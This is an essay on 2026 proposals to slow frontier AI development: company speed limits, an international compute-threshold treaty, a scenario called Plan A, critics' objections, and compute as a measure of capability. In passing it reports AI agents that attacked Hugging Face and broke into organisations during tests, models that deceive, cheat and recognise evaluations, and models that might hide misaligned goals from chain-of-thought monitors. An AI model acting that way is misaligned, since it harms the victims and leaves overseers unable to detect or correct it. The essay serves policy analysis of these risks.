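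OpenAI does support some legislation. In June it published a blueprint for a federal framework that would write recent and pending state laws into national law, as Khan (2026) describes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. But Amodei's speed limit depends on Congress, while Pachocki's could start as soon as enough developers agreed. That would be faster, though a company such as SpaceXAI could decline.

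The two companies also disagree about when to speed up again. Pachocki would lift the first limit when monitoring has improved, with a milestone such as a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes down as it works and look for signs of bad intentions. InfoCom reports that OpenAI has found monitoring gets harder as models become more capable. According to Free Press Journal, Pachocki expects present methods of auditing alignment to get worse and models to get better at noticing when they are being tested. His limit would stay in place if none of this had improved, whereas a waiting period would end unless the regulator extended it. Mint's *Explained* reports that he wants an industry standard to set out in advance what developers must achieve before they pass the limit.

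Altman and Brockman go further than Pachocki and Amodei in arguing that AI vastly beyond human understanding might escape human control even if its developers had aligned it perfectly. Their limit on how far AI may surpass people could therefore stay in place after alignment research had succeeded. Altman thinks society has to decide how much smarter than people AI should become, which he calls "a very deep question" in a post quoted in Mint's *People must remain in control of future*. Amodei makes a much narrower argument for an extra year or two so that safety research can catch up, after which developers would have less reason to slow down.

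### Would more time make AI safer?

People who favour pacing assume that the extra time would be used well. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes here for himself, distinguishes restraint on capabilities from progress in safety and from the evaluation of risk. Restraint can delay a dangerous model, but the model will be just as dangerous when it arrives unless safety or evaluation improves in the meantime.

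A slowdown helps safety researchers prepare only if it slows capabilities more than it slows their own work. Suppose models will reach a dangerous level in 12 months, and safety researchers need 24 months at their present speed to be ready. Halving the growth of capabilities would give them 24 months. But if their work also ran at half speed, they would complete only 12 months' worth, the same as without a slowdown. If their work slowed by a quarter, they would complete 18 months' worth, which is better but still not enough.

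Safety research and capabilities work may not slow equally, because developers can move people from one to the other. Mynavi News reports that Anthropic has in recent months shifted dozens of technical employees into safety and related work, mostly from its reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models) teams, and is moving more than 100 others. A company can also let safety researchers use a new model while barring others from using it to build the next one, as Anthropic does in its trial of a waiting period.

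Pachocki gives another reason for a joint slowdown, perhaps without intending to. He expects AI to help with alignment and monitoring, but doubts that this work will speed up enough to match the full acceleration possible in pretraining. If AI assistance made capability research five times faster and safety research only twice as fast, safety research would fall further behind while both used the assistance freely. A rule that withheld it from both would improve the balance, because capability research would slow down more. These figures are invented, but the argument holds as long as AI speeds up capability research more than safety research, and Pachocki is in a good position to judge whether it does. Mowshowitz quotes a commenter named Nick who used to think slowing down was pointless, but changed his mind after seeing how much agents had sped up the best alignment researchers he knew.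 Nick now thinks that six more months might decide how things turn out.

The most serious doubt comes from Amodei's own comparison with bacteria. If the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much about today's, then today's may be too weak for them to learn enough about models that would be truly dangerous. Amodei answers that models have since crossed an important threshold, because they now act, deceive and cheat in ways that researchers can examine. That is a fair answer for those behaviours, but it is less reassuring about a model that recognises every test, and Pachocki expects models to move in that direction. Time spent on current models would help least with faults that appear only in stronger ones.

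Progress can also build up during a slowdown. When Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run, it continued smaller internal research projects, according to Mynavi News. If researchers find better training methods during a delay, and the company keeps buying chips, the eventual model may be stronger than the one it would have trained on the original date. Anthropic and OpenAI also kept releasing frontier models after September, explaining that they meant to moderate the pace and not to stop, according to the Bulgarian report *Страх от загуба на контрол*. A postponed date alone is therefore weak evidence of how much time anyone has gained.

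Anthropic has reassigned staff, put sensitive models on more tightly restricted computers and begun revising its training data, but nobody has yet shown that the time gained in 2026 has made models safer. A better test of safety would be whether outside evaluators find that agents stronger than those that attacked Hugging Face break out of bounds less often under comparable conditions. If so, the case for further delay would be much stronger. Otherwise, Pachocki's kind of limit would look better than a waiting period, because it would stay in force until someone solved the problem, without a regulator having to extend it.

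### How much delay a lead can pay for

Amodei says that a coordinated slowdown would not sacrifice companies' commercial advantage or America's lead in AI. This is mostly right about companies under the same law, because if each slows by a similar amount, each roughly keeps its place and customers have no faster supplier to turn to. Many employees who want to slow down also care about the American lead. Dylan Moore, who works on robotics at OpenAI, signed the July statement but insisted that the United States keep its edge and not slow down while its competitors advance.

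If American developers slow down and Chinese ones do not, the total delay before the Chinese catch up equals the American lead, however gently the Americans slow down. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei says that only a few months usually separate the American frontier developers from one another, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months. With a nine-month lead, if the Americans drop to half speed, the Chinese catch up after 18 months. In that time the Americans do nine months' work at the old pace, so the delay is nine months. At three-quarters speed, the Chinese catch up after 36 months, in which the Americans do 27 months' work, and the delay is again nine months.

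A slowdown of two or three months therefore gives up fairly little, even if Amodei's estimate of the lead is somewhat too generous. It would leave the United States ahead, and it would be worthwhile if it prevented one serious accident. But Amodei says he hopes for an extra year or two, which is longer than most of the leads he describes. American companies could get that much time only if Chinese development slowed as well. If Chinese developers ran at three-quarters of their present speed while American ones ran at half, the same nine-month lead would last 36 months, and American development would be delayed by 18 months.

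Chinese progress might slow somewhat without any agreement. To the extent that Chinese companies improve their models by distilling American ones, slower American progress gives them less to copy. Export controls could have a larger effect, if they work. Otherwise, the longer delay depends on China's consent, and the plan's main benefit then requires Amodei's third step, which he thinks is among the hardest to achieve.

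## The view that only an international agreement to stop or hold development is enough

Some people who worry about superintelligence think only an agreement between rival governments will be enough. They want governments to keep AI below a dangerous level everywhere until someone can show how to develop it further safely.

The public demand for a halt dates from March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter. The signatories asked every laboratory to stop training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. No leading laboratory stopped. A newer statement, published by late 2025 and signed by tens of thousands of people, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it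 can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, cites this statement and sets out how such a ban could work as a treaty.

### Why slowing down may not remove the danger

Suppose one of the next ten generations of models will be the first that people cannot control, and nobody knows which. A company that slows from training a new generation every six months to one every year will still train all ten. The extra time helps only if researchers use it to find out which generation is dangerous or to make that generation safe. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubt that researchers will do either soon. They say that nobody can reliably predict when models will gain dangerous capabilities, and that developers have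 failed at much easier problems, such as stopping their models from lying to users. They therefore want a limit well below any level that might be dangerous.

Warnings may not arrive in time either. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, says that a clever enough model with the wrong goals might realise this and hide them until it no longer had to. Developers who rely on finding and fixing faults would then not see the problem.

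A late halt would also be harder to enforce. Once somebody has trained a model that can cause a catastrophe, governments have to control everyone who runs it as well as everyone who trains new ones.

This reasoning is a strong objection to a waiting period and a weaker one to Pachocki's limit, though he too would have to choose a level without knowing where the danger begins.

On this view, a long halt also has to cover every country. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused but did not stop anyone else, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

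Kokotajlo's own group, the AI Futures Project, thinks that a limit in one country would achieve more than these figures suggest. Its paper *How to pace the US frontier*, published the week after the employees' July statement, argues that slowing American companies would also slow the Chinese ones that copy from them. The group believes that the US government could already impose such a limit. But in the paper's illustrative example, going at full speed carries a 75% chance that AI irreversibly takes over, and the best regime that still keeps America ahead of China lowers it to about 40%. Someone can therefore favour a national limit and still think it far from enough.

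### A ban on training above 10^24 FLOP

Scher and colleagues published their proposal in the proceedings of the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. The United States and China would lead a coalition and be the first members of an Executive Council that governs the agreement. The council could admit other powerful states, but Scher and colleagues want to keep it small so it can change the rules quickly.

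The coalition would prohibit any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring by the coalition's authorities, and smaller runs would need no permission. The upper threshold is low by current standards. The run of 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP used as an example earlier is 350 times the limit, and two fairly modest models of 2025, DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24), are four to five times the limit. The proposal sets the threshold low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and a limit that turned out to be too high could be disastrous. The parties could change both thresholds during negotiations or later.

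Governments would also have to find the world's existing AI chips, track new ones and monitor their use. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. Sixteen of these Nvidia AI chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, 16 of them need about 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, the threshold for requiring approval, and about five years to reach 10^24, the threshold for prohibition. Someone with a permitted cluster could therefore do some training without the required approval, but could hardly carry out a prohibited run in secret without combining several clusters.

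A limit on computing power would not work for long by itself, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less of it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount needed for a given level of capability falls to a third each year. After five years at that rate, a legal training run of 10^24 FLOP would produce a model that would take about 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP to train today, so the limit would have stopped very little. A single discovery, the transformer design behind current language models, saved roughly two years' worth of computing, according to the same research.

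The coalition would therefore ban research that advances general AI towards superintelligence or makes cheating harder to detect. Officials would enforce the ban through intelligence work, whistleblowers and interviews with researchers. Inspectors would check that developers used only approved methods in the medium-sized training runs, since an unfamiliar method would suggest that someone had done forbidden research.

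People could keep using existing AI, and companies could still develop specialised systems such as self-driving cars. This makes the proposal much less drastic than switching AI off, but it relies on existing models being fairly safe to run. The proposal acknowledges that governments would also have to restrict the use of any model that could do a large part of AI research. It was written before Amodei reported in September 2026 that the partial form of recursive self-improvement had begun, so a treaty signed now might well need these stricter controls.

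Members would first restrict exports of chips and chipmaking machines to governments outside the agreement. If anyone still tried to build superintelligence, members would use diplomacy and sanctions, and could escalate to other ways of disrupting the project.

### A ceiling that rises until 2040

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, released in July 2026, contains a scenario called Plan A, in which governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2040* presents Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction. The scenario assumes that the US government makes good choices, while other governments pursue their own interests and try to cheat when they would benefit. *AI 2040* also compares Plan A with several alternatives, ranging from Plan D, in which the United States develops AI as fast as it can, to Plan S, for "shut it all down".

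Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August that nothing important happens in the scenario until the United States makes a deal with China. In it, Congress passes a transparency law in 2027, AI is the dominant issue in the 2028 presidential election, and the next president seeks an agreement. According to *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a*, written by a reader, each country then declares its computing infrastructure, and the whole world stops training new models while the governments negotiate.

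Scott Alexander, who wrote part of Plan A, describes its later stages in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips and move nearly all existing ones into data centres that each side can audit. Training resumes in the early 2030s under a limit on capability, which both countries raise together, at the same rate. Existing companies continue to train and sell models, and people everywhere can use them. In the mid-2030s, developers pause at models about as capable as the best human experts. They keep these models in guarded data centres and set vast numbers of them to work on alignment. When people are very confident that the models are aligned, possibly around 2040, governments give the models final control over such things as nuclear weapons, and the models begin building superintelligence soon afterwards.

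Plan A mainly slows the use of AI to improve AI. Economic growth would still speed up. According to 80,000 Hours, output in the scenario is growing by about 85% a year by 2032–33, and by 2036–37 only 8% of Americans are in paid work, with the rest living on a dividend from the state.

Data centres would also multiply under the deal, so if it collapsed, a new race would run faster than the one it had stopped. Kokotajlo guesses that ten times as much computing power makes AI research about three times faster. By that guess, a hundredfold increase would make the new race about ten times faster. The authors therefore want each government to be able to destroy the other's new data centres with built-in kill switches. In case those fail, they suggest that the United States build its new centres in Mongolia and China build its own in Canada, so that either side could seize or destroy the other's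 without attacking its homeland.

### What states would give up, and what would end the restriction

Scher and colleagues want governments to stop people from discovering better training methods, while Kokotajlo wants companies to publish theirs. Companies would also publish records of everything they do in training centres, though customers' conversations would stay private. Under Plan A, Anthropic would have to show the architecture of its models to every competitor in the world, which is information it does not yet show METR.

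Publication makes it easier to see what a company is doing and lets other countries catch up, which Kokotajlo counts as a benefit because it spreads power. But it would also help anyone training a model in secret. His group argues that a project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones. That is plausible as long as the open projects keep advancing, but under a complete halt, a secret project could catch up.

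The United States would lose its lead under both designs. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this and add that inspections might leak sensitive information. In their design, the coalition's authorities would approve individual training runs. In Plan A, each government would regulate its own companies and the others would check that it did. This would take away less national authority, but each government would also have to give its main rival a switch that could destroy much of its own economy. It is hard to say which demand governments would resent more.

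Neither restriction has a fixed end date. Scher and colleagues expect that theirs could last decades. They suggest lifting it after alignment researchers have built a record of success over years, experts agree that the researchers' methods would work on superintelligence, and governments have strong controls on misuse and a jointly monitored project to continue the work. Under Plan A, development resumes much sooner but in steps, and the pause in the mid-2030s can continue indefinitely if nobody has solved alignment.

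Somebody would still have to decide when to lift the restriction. A critical post, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that Plan A has no decision procedures and amounts to half a deal. The complaint is fair because two governments could monitor each other's data centres perfectly and still disagree about whether to raise the limit. Scher and colleagues name a council to make such decisions but leave the exact conditions for lifting the restriction open to debate.

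### Could a halt last long enough?

Alexander thinks that an agreement with no plan for using the time it gains would eventually fail. He notes that the American and Russian treaties on nuclear arms held for decades before the last one expired in 2026, while the nuclear deal with Iran barely survived two years. By his account, the AI Futures Project expects governments to find about 98.5% of existing chips, and calculates that a country using the hidden 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. That estimate probably depends on training methods improving more slowly than they have lately. If the computing power needed to train a given model keeps falling by two-thirds each year, then after four years 1.5% of the chips could train anything that all of them could have trained at the start.

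Scher and colleagues reply that nobody knows how hard alignment is, so governments should prepare for a long halt and shorten it if they can. They accept that five years might reduce the risk substantially, and that the agreement may fail before it has achieved its purpose. Leaders may then have to choose between letting a secret project build superintelligence first and abandoning the agreement to build it themselves. Kokotajlo's group is not much more confident in its own plan. Its members put the chance that governments adopt something like Plan A at 5–20%, and Kokotajlo gives roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if they do.

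### Who would police the researchers, and who would police the police?

Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea" but consider it necessary because capabilities would otherwise keep rising under any limit on computing power. They expect the ban to affect few people, since perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands have the skills to do the forbidden work. But regulators would have to separate that work from safety research, which the halt is supposed to make time for. The AI Futures Project thinks this would be very difficult, partly because most research is probably a mixture of both. If so, regulators would either forbid useful safety work or permit some progress in capabilities.

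Tracking researchers and computers would also give governments powers they could abuse. Scher and colleagues accept this, but argue that a race is worse because it could leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever built. As safeguards, they propose joint controls, narrow legal powers and openness, and they note that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict nuclear research. Their argument is persuasive if superintelligence is close and its builders can control it. If it is far off, people would live under surveillance for years when there was no such danger to avoid. Kokotajlo instead relies on publication and on having several companies in several countries, so that courts, legislatures and outside scientists can see what anyone with a large number of AI models is doing with them.

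### The price of waiting

A halt would delay medicines and other benefits that stronger models might bring, and some people would die who could have lived. Scher and colleagues list the loss of beneficial capabilities among the drawbacks of their agreement and judge that even a 10% chance of extinction outweighs it. Kokotajlo argues that the loss is smaller than it looks. He expects that if all progress stopped today, people would spend the next 20 years finding uses for existing models, with effects as large as those of the internet.

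Alexander goes further and claims that Plan A would deliver more than most enthusiasts for fast development expect without it, including cures for cancer by 2035 and double- or triple-digit economic growth. But he thinks that delaying AI to make it safer would also leave people exposed for longer to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers that it might help prevent, and he would accept a delay of decades but not centuries. His prediction also depends on powerful AI being close. If AI is on course to produce only a few impressive inventions in the 2040s, he writes, "I'm wrong about everything".

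## The view that common limits would do more harm than good

Amodei and the supporters of a treaty disagree about how far to restrict AI, but they all think some common limit would make people safer. Their critics think a limit would do more harm than good, though their reasons are not always consistent with one another. President Trump wants the United States to beat China. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, believes each company already has good reasons to slow down when it needs to. Elon Musk supports pacing in general but expects research to continue at its present speed. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, prefers voluntary standards to government orders.

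Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported that Amodei's proposals had been received with little enthusiasm outside Anthropic. That overlooks the endorsements he received in September, though a rival commits to much less by praising an essay than by supporting a law.

### Beating China

"Whoever wins AI, wins," Trump said in September, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. He argues that the United States leads China and that tighter rules would put the lead at risk. The argument holds only if the winner could control what it built. Trump denies that there is much danger. He phoned Jensen Huang, the head of the chip designer Nvidia, while Huang was speaking at a conference, called the warnings "a hoax" and said that robots would not take over the world.

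He offered no evidence for this. The attack on Hugging Face shows that agents can do serious things their developer never asked for, though it doesn't show that AI could take over the world. Without the premise about danger, Trump's argument supports the narrower conclusion that America should not slow down by more than its lead, which Amodei already accepts.

The same reasoning applies to any limit that leaves out a capable developer, whether that developer is in China, works in secret or is a domestic rival that never signed. For now, the best answer from supporters of a limit is to keep it brief and hold back the developers outside it. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei asks Congress for three bills meant to restrain China, including one on chip security.

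The administration accepts some oversight. Black Enterprise's *Trump Condemns Warnings From AI Experts As A ‘Sick Conspiracy’* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance said it wants to regulate AI "smartly". The accord that Trump signed two weeks later calls for companies to work with outside auditors. Even some people who reject limits therefore support outside evaluation, which is partly why it has moved faster.

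David Sacks, the former Trump official who dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down alone, makes an argument that doesn't depend on China. He wrote on 13 September that a company that finds its unreleased models frightening should slow down and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He also argued that caution serves companies' own interests, because they face massive product liability if their models enable a truly damaging cyberattack. This is a fair challenge to Amodei, who had just warned of hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If he believes that, Anthropic should take precautions whatever its rivals do. But its precautions would not protect anyone from a rival's agents, and Sacks's advice would not restrain a company that should be frightened by its models but isn't.

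### Safety as a selling point

In a post on 15 September, Zuckerberg said he expects trust and alignment to become the most important differences between companies' models (quoted in Mathur, 2026, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*). He argues that people will not want agents that ignore their instructions, and that companies are liable when their systems cause harm. A company that neglects safety should therefore lose customers and money even without an agreement among its rivals. Two weeks later, the White House accord adopted much the same principle, making every company "responsible for developing its own technology safely" (quoted in Common Dreams, 2026, *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'*).

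Huang agrees. According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), he calls safety an engineering matter and argues that people can control AI because people build it. But building a model does not guarantee control over it, since developers often discover what it can do only after training it. Huang also has a financial interest in fast development, because AI companies buy his company's chips.

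Zuckerberg's argument is better, but it depends on customers noticing when a model is unsafe. They would soon abandon an agent that deleted their files, but they have much less reason to leave a company whose agents serve them well and attack a stranger during an internal test. Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), America's consumer protection and competition agency, uses Meta's history against him in *Slippery slop*. She writes that Meta began governing itself around 2018, and that jury trials have since revealed it was concealing evidence of serious harm to children and teenagers. If she is right, a company can keep its customers for years while hiding evidence that its products cause harm.

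As evidence that companies can act alone, Zuckerberg says Meta delayed its Muse model for several months to work on safety and security and did not ask anyone else to wait. This shows that a large company will sometimes accept a delay, but delaying a release is not the same as pausing research.

He also says Meta has committed most of its computing power to products that serve people, rather than to "racing towards recursive self-improvement", and that other companies could do the same. If they all did, and outsiders could check, the result would be a common limit similar to the one Amodei wants. But the promise is loose, because a company that doubled its computing power every year could keep 51% for its customers and still double the computing power it uses for self-improvement. Zuckerberg seems to disagree with Amodei mainly about whether anyone should be able to compel restraint, and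 less about whether restraint is good.

### Continuing research but withholding the results

Musk endorsed Amodei's essay, but Outlook India reports that he thinks research itself is unlikely to slow. In his view, companies could still withhold new capabilities from public use. Withholding them would be easier to arrange than a limit on research, because outsiders can see what a company sells. It would also help with dangers that come from customers, such as criminals who use a model to write malicious software.

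Musk's proposal would do much less about dangers that arise inside a company. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in OpenAI's own test, so a ban on releasing them would not have stopped the attack. A company could also keep using a withheld model to build the next one. The public would then lose the benefits of the new model while the company kept them, and the gap between what companies have and what everyone else knows about would grow. The proposal could complement a limit on development but would be a poor replacement for one.

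### What delay would cost

Amodei himself has given some of the best arguments for the claim that delay is harmful. In September he wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that his father had died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right about the cures, each year of delay would lead to many avoidable deaths. Delay would also postpone better tools for defending computers against attack.

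Suppose that advanced AI would prevent six million deaths a year, so that delaying it by one year would result in six million more deaths. Six million is 0.075% of the world's eight billion people. The delay would therefore still save more lives than it lost, on average, if it lowered the chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone by more than 0.075 percentage points. Anyone who thinks a one-year slowdown would reduce that risk by even one percentage point should accept it. A critic can reply that the reduction is speculative, while the sick people are real, or that a slowdown would increase the risk by letting careless developers catch up. The disagreement is then about whether slowing down makes AI safer, which the value of medicine can't settle.

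Some version of this objection applies to every limit that works, because the general abilities that make a model dangerous also make it useful. Altman, who supports pacing, accepts this. He wrote that safety work has "significant costs" and that progress should be slower than it could be, according to the Los Angeles Times. But how much benefit is lost depends heavily on the limit's design. A waiting period that applies only to AI research lets hospitals use a new model on the day it is finished, while a low cap on all training would delay medical models unless it exempted them.

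### Rules that suit the companies already ahead

Sacks also accused Amodei of "regulatory capture", which happens when an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. He believes the leading companies want rules that would hold back newer rivals. Rules usually do this by imposing costs that are the same for companies of any size. If audits, evaluators and risk reports cost $50 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of it on compliance, while a newcomer with $200 million spends 25%.

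Rules can also put open models, which anyone can download and run, at a disadvantage. In June, Amodei proposed that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of a dangerous model (Turan, 2026, *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models*). A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall copies that people have downloaded. A regulator would probably have to be stricter with open models before release, and might forbid the most capable ones altogether. That would remove some of the closed companies' cheapest competitors, even if supporters could defend it as a proper response to a risk nobody can undo.

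Trump made nearly the opposite complaint, asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". A rule that ruined the leading companies would not protect them, so he and Sacks cannot both be right about the same rule, though each could be right about a different one. Expensive paperwork burdens small companies most, whereas a cap or waiting period that binds only the most capable developers gives the others time to catch up.

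Several people raise the question of regulatory capture without opposing limits. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked everyone to slow down. Karpf wants someone else to set the pace. The Los Angeles Times quotes Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller Canadian company Cohere, objecting to "a small group of commercially aligned companies" writing the rules with an exemption from antitrust law. Gabriela Ramos, in *What Amodei’s call for an AI pause gets wrong*, suspects that the companies are offering their own rules to head off stricter ones from governments.

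Amodei's November proposals count somewhat against these suspicions. He would let states pass tougher laws and leave companies liable for negligence, and a company using regulation to protect itself would want neither. Anthropic might still benefit from the rest of the law. But the risk of capture is an objection to how a limit is written, and exempting small developers and having a public body draft the rules, rather than the leading companies, could reduce it.

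### The power to stop a company

An enforceable limit requires someone who can order a developer to stop, and that person might use the power for other purposes. A government could hold up a company that criticised it, favour one that gave it money, or keep the strongest models for its own police and armed forces. This worry is plausible. Chitwood (2026) reported in *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed Is 'A Strong and Smart President'* that Trump also belittled Amodei personally when he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Under Amodei's plan, officials Trump appointed might decide whether Anthropic could train its next model.

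Amodei has partly accepted the point. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei calls for stronger regulation of AI* (Leath, 2026) reports that he told ABC News the government should be able to block unsafe models "in a narrow way". In CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, he says that a single government could abuse AI as easily as a single company could, and he would prefer some form of joint oversight by several elected governments.

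The danger grows with the judgement that a limit requires. Officials have much more to decide under a rule against "unacceptable risk" than under a 60-day wait, written into law, that they cannot extend. Legislators could reduce the danger by publishing the tests in advance, requiring written reasons and giving companies a quick appeal to a court. Those measures would not remove the objection entirely, because it applies to any limit with real enforcement.

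Having no limit could also concentrate power, since Scher and colleagues warn that a race could leave a handful of people in control. Trump's alternative, in which people rely on the president, is the least attractive on this count because it depends on trust in one man and sets no rules for him. Zuckerberg's preference for a balance of power among many developers is more consistent, but it works only if none of them pulls far ahead.

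### Voluntary standards and the courts

Cato's critics of regulation accept that companies should follow safety standards, but want those standards to be flexible and voluntary. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) calls the White House accord a positive step in many ways because it moves towards self-regulation. He also argues, in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (2026), for a federal statute that would override state laws, since a patchwork of them is costly and confusing. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026), written after Democrats won control of Congress, he saw an opening for a light law that addresses the main concerns and could still escape a presidential veto.

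Voluntary standards let a company do the minimum. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that the accord lets companies define the scope of their own oversight. Companies also do not have to publish their audit results, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*. This is a problem for anyone who relies on the market to reward safety, because customers cannot choose the safest company if they never see the results. Compulsory publication would fix this without limiting how fast anyone develops AI, and a market liberal could reasonably support it.

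Liability adds a penalty, because product liability law makes a company pay when a defective product hurts someone, and negligence law makes it pay for harm that reasonable care would have prevented. Khan notes that several judges have already let such cases against AI companies go beyond the first stage. Liability has three advantages over a limit: no regulator has to guess which level of capability is dangerous, nobody gains the power to stop a rival, and the company chooses the precautions, since it knows its models best.

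Liability works worst for the disasters that supporters of a limit fear most, because a company can lose only what it is worth, and nobody would be left to sue after a catastrophe that killed everyone. Suppose a company worth $500 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $5 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $50 billion, but the company's own expected loss is only $5 billion. It would have no financial reason to spend $10 billion on removing the risk, even though doing so would prevent $50 billion in expected damage.

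Victims must also know they have been harmed. PYMNTS reports that some organisations never noticed that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had broken into them. Because negligence depends on what counts as reasonable care, a company in a race can also defend weak precautions by pointing out that its rivals' are no better.

Amodei wants both liability and regulation. In his November essay he wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", and he rejected the claim that liability alone is enough. Mowshowitz quotes these passages and agrees with them. The weaknesses of liability support Amodei on both points. But they do not show that the additional regulation has to limit development, since compulsory testing, published audits and a duty to report break-ins would also help victims and courts. Khan, who trusts the companies least, asks for mandatory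 testing, independent supervision and the break-up of the largest AI companies, but not for a common speed limit.

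## Can a number cap how capable a model is?

Anyone who drafts a limit on AI needs a quantity that inspectors can measure, and capability isn't one. A model can write excellent software and still fail at a simple puzzle, and it may have abilities that nobody has thought to test. Drafters therefore have to choose a proxy, such as the number of operations used in training, how well the model predicts text, or its scores on a set of tasks.

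### Counting the operations

Training compute is the easiest of these to count. A developer can add up chip time or calculate the total from the model's design. Training takes roughly six operations per token for each active parameter, an adjustable number the model uses when it processes a token. A model with one trillion active parameters that trains on 80 trillion tokens therefore needs about 4.8 × 10^26 FLOP. The developer chooses both figures before training starts, so it knows in advance whether a run will break a limit.

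The count also ties a limit to physical equipment. If each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, 100,000 chips would take about 145 days to perform 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and a site of that size is hard to hide. Sastry, Heim and Belfield (2024) noted that governments and companies had already started using computing power to govern AI.

A compute threshold can trigger regulation instead of capping development. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* considers thresholds as triggers, and the European Union's AI Act used a figure of 10^25 FLOP this way when legislators adopted it in 2024. A trigger can be crude because a developer whose harmless model exceeds it only does some unnecessary testing, whereas a cap at the same level would stop the model altogether. Even triggers go out of date, and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre has examined how to adjust them and when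 in a project a developer knows that it will exceed one.

### Why a fixed cap loses force

The main weakness of such a cap is that training keeps getting more efficient, which Scher and colleagues' treaty already allows for. Researchers usually account for this by multiplying a model's training compute by the gain in efficiency since some starting date, as Ho (2026) explains in *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The product, called effective compute, is the amount of compute the same result would have needed with the methods of that date.

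Suppose governments cap every training run at 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If efficiency triples each year, then after two years a run that complies with the cap matches a run of 4.5 × 10^27 FLOP today, nine times the cap. If efficiency grows sixfold each year, it matches a run of 1.8 × 10^28 FLOP today, 36 times the cap.

To hold effective compute steady, regulators would have to lower the cap after two years to about 5.6 × 10^25 FLOP if efficiency grew threefold a year, or to 1.4 × 10^25 if it grew sixfold. They would have to choose without knowing which rate was right. If they assumed threefold growth and the truth was sixfold, a legal run could use four times as much effective compute as they intended.

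The rates in this example fall within the published range. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a gain of two to six times a year, citing a 2024 study. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three similar estimates. The research institute Epoch AI found that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, or a gain of 2.8 times a year. Amodei's 2025 guess was about four times a year, and Gundlach and colleagues estimated about three.

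Other estimates are much higher and less certain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared individual models that reached the same capability with different amounts of training compute, and found a median gain of around ten times a year, though it calls this method "quite unreliable". MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looked at how much less compute later models need to reach a given level of capability. At 60 times a year, two years after a model was trained at the cap, a follower could match it with about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, far below any threshold meant for the frontier.

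Ho surveyed the literature and found estimates from 1.1 to 300 times a year. The data are poor because developers rarely publish how much compute they used and tests don't stay useful long enough to show a trend. His own best guess is ten times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between two and 50. Compounded over two years, the ends of that range differ by a factor of 625, so nobody today could write a reliable schedule for lowering the cap.

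The worked example may exaggerate, because gains in efficiency can depend on the scale of training. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) examined an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Its experiments at small scales and a survey of other innovations explained less than a hundredfold. Most of the rest came from a few methods that help more as training runs get larger. According to figures Ho gives from the same work, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP.

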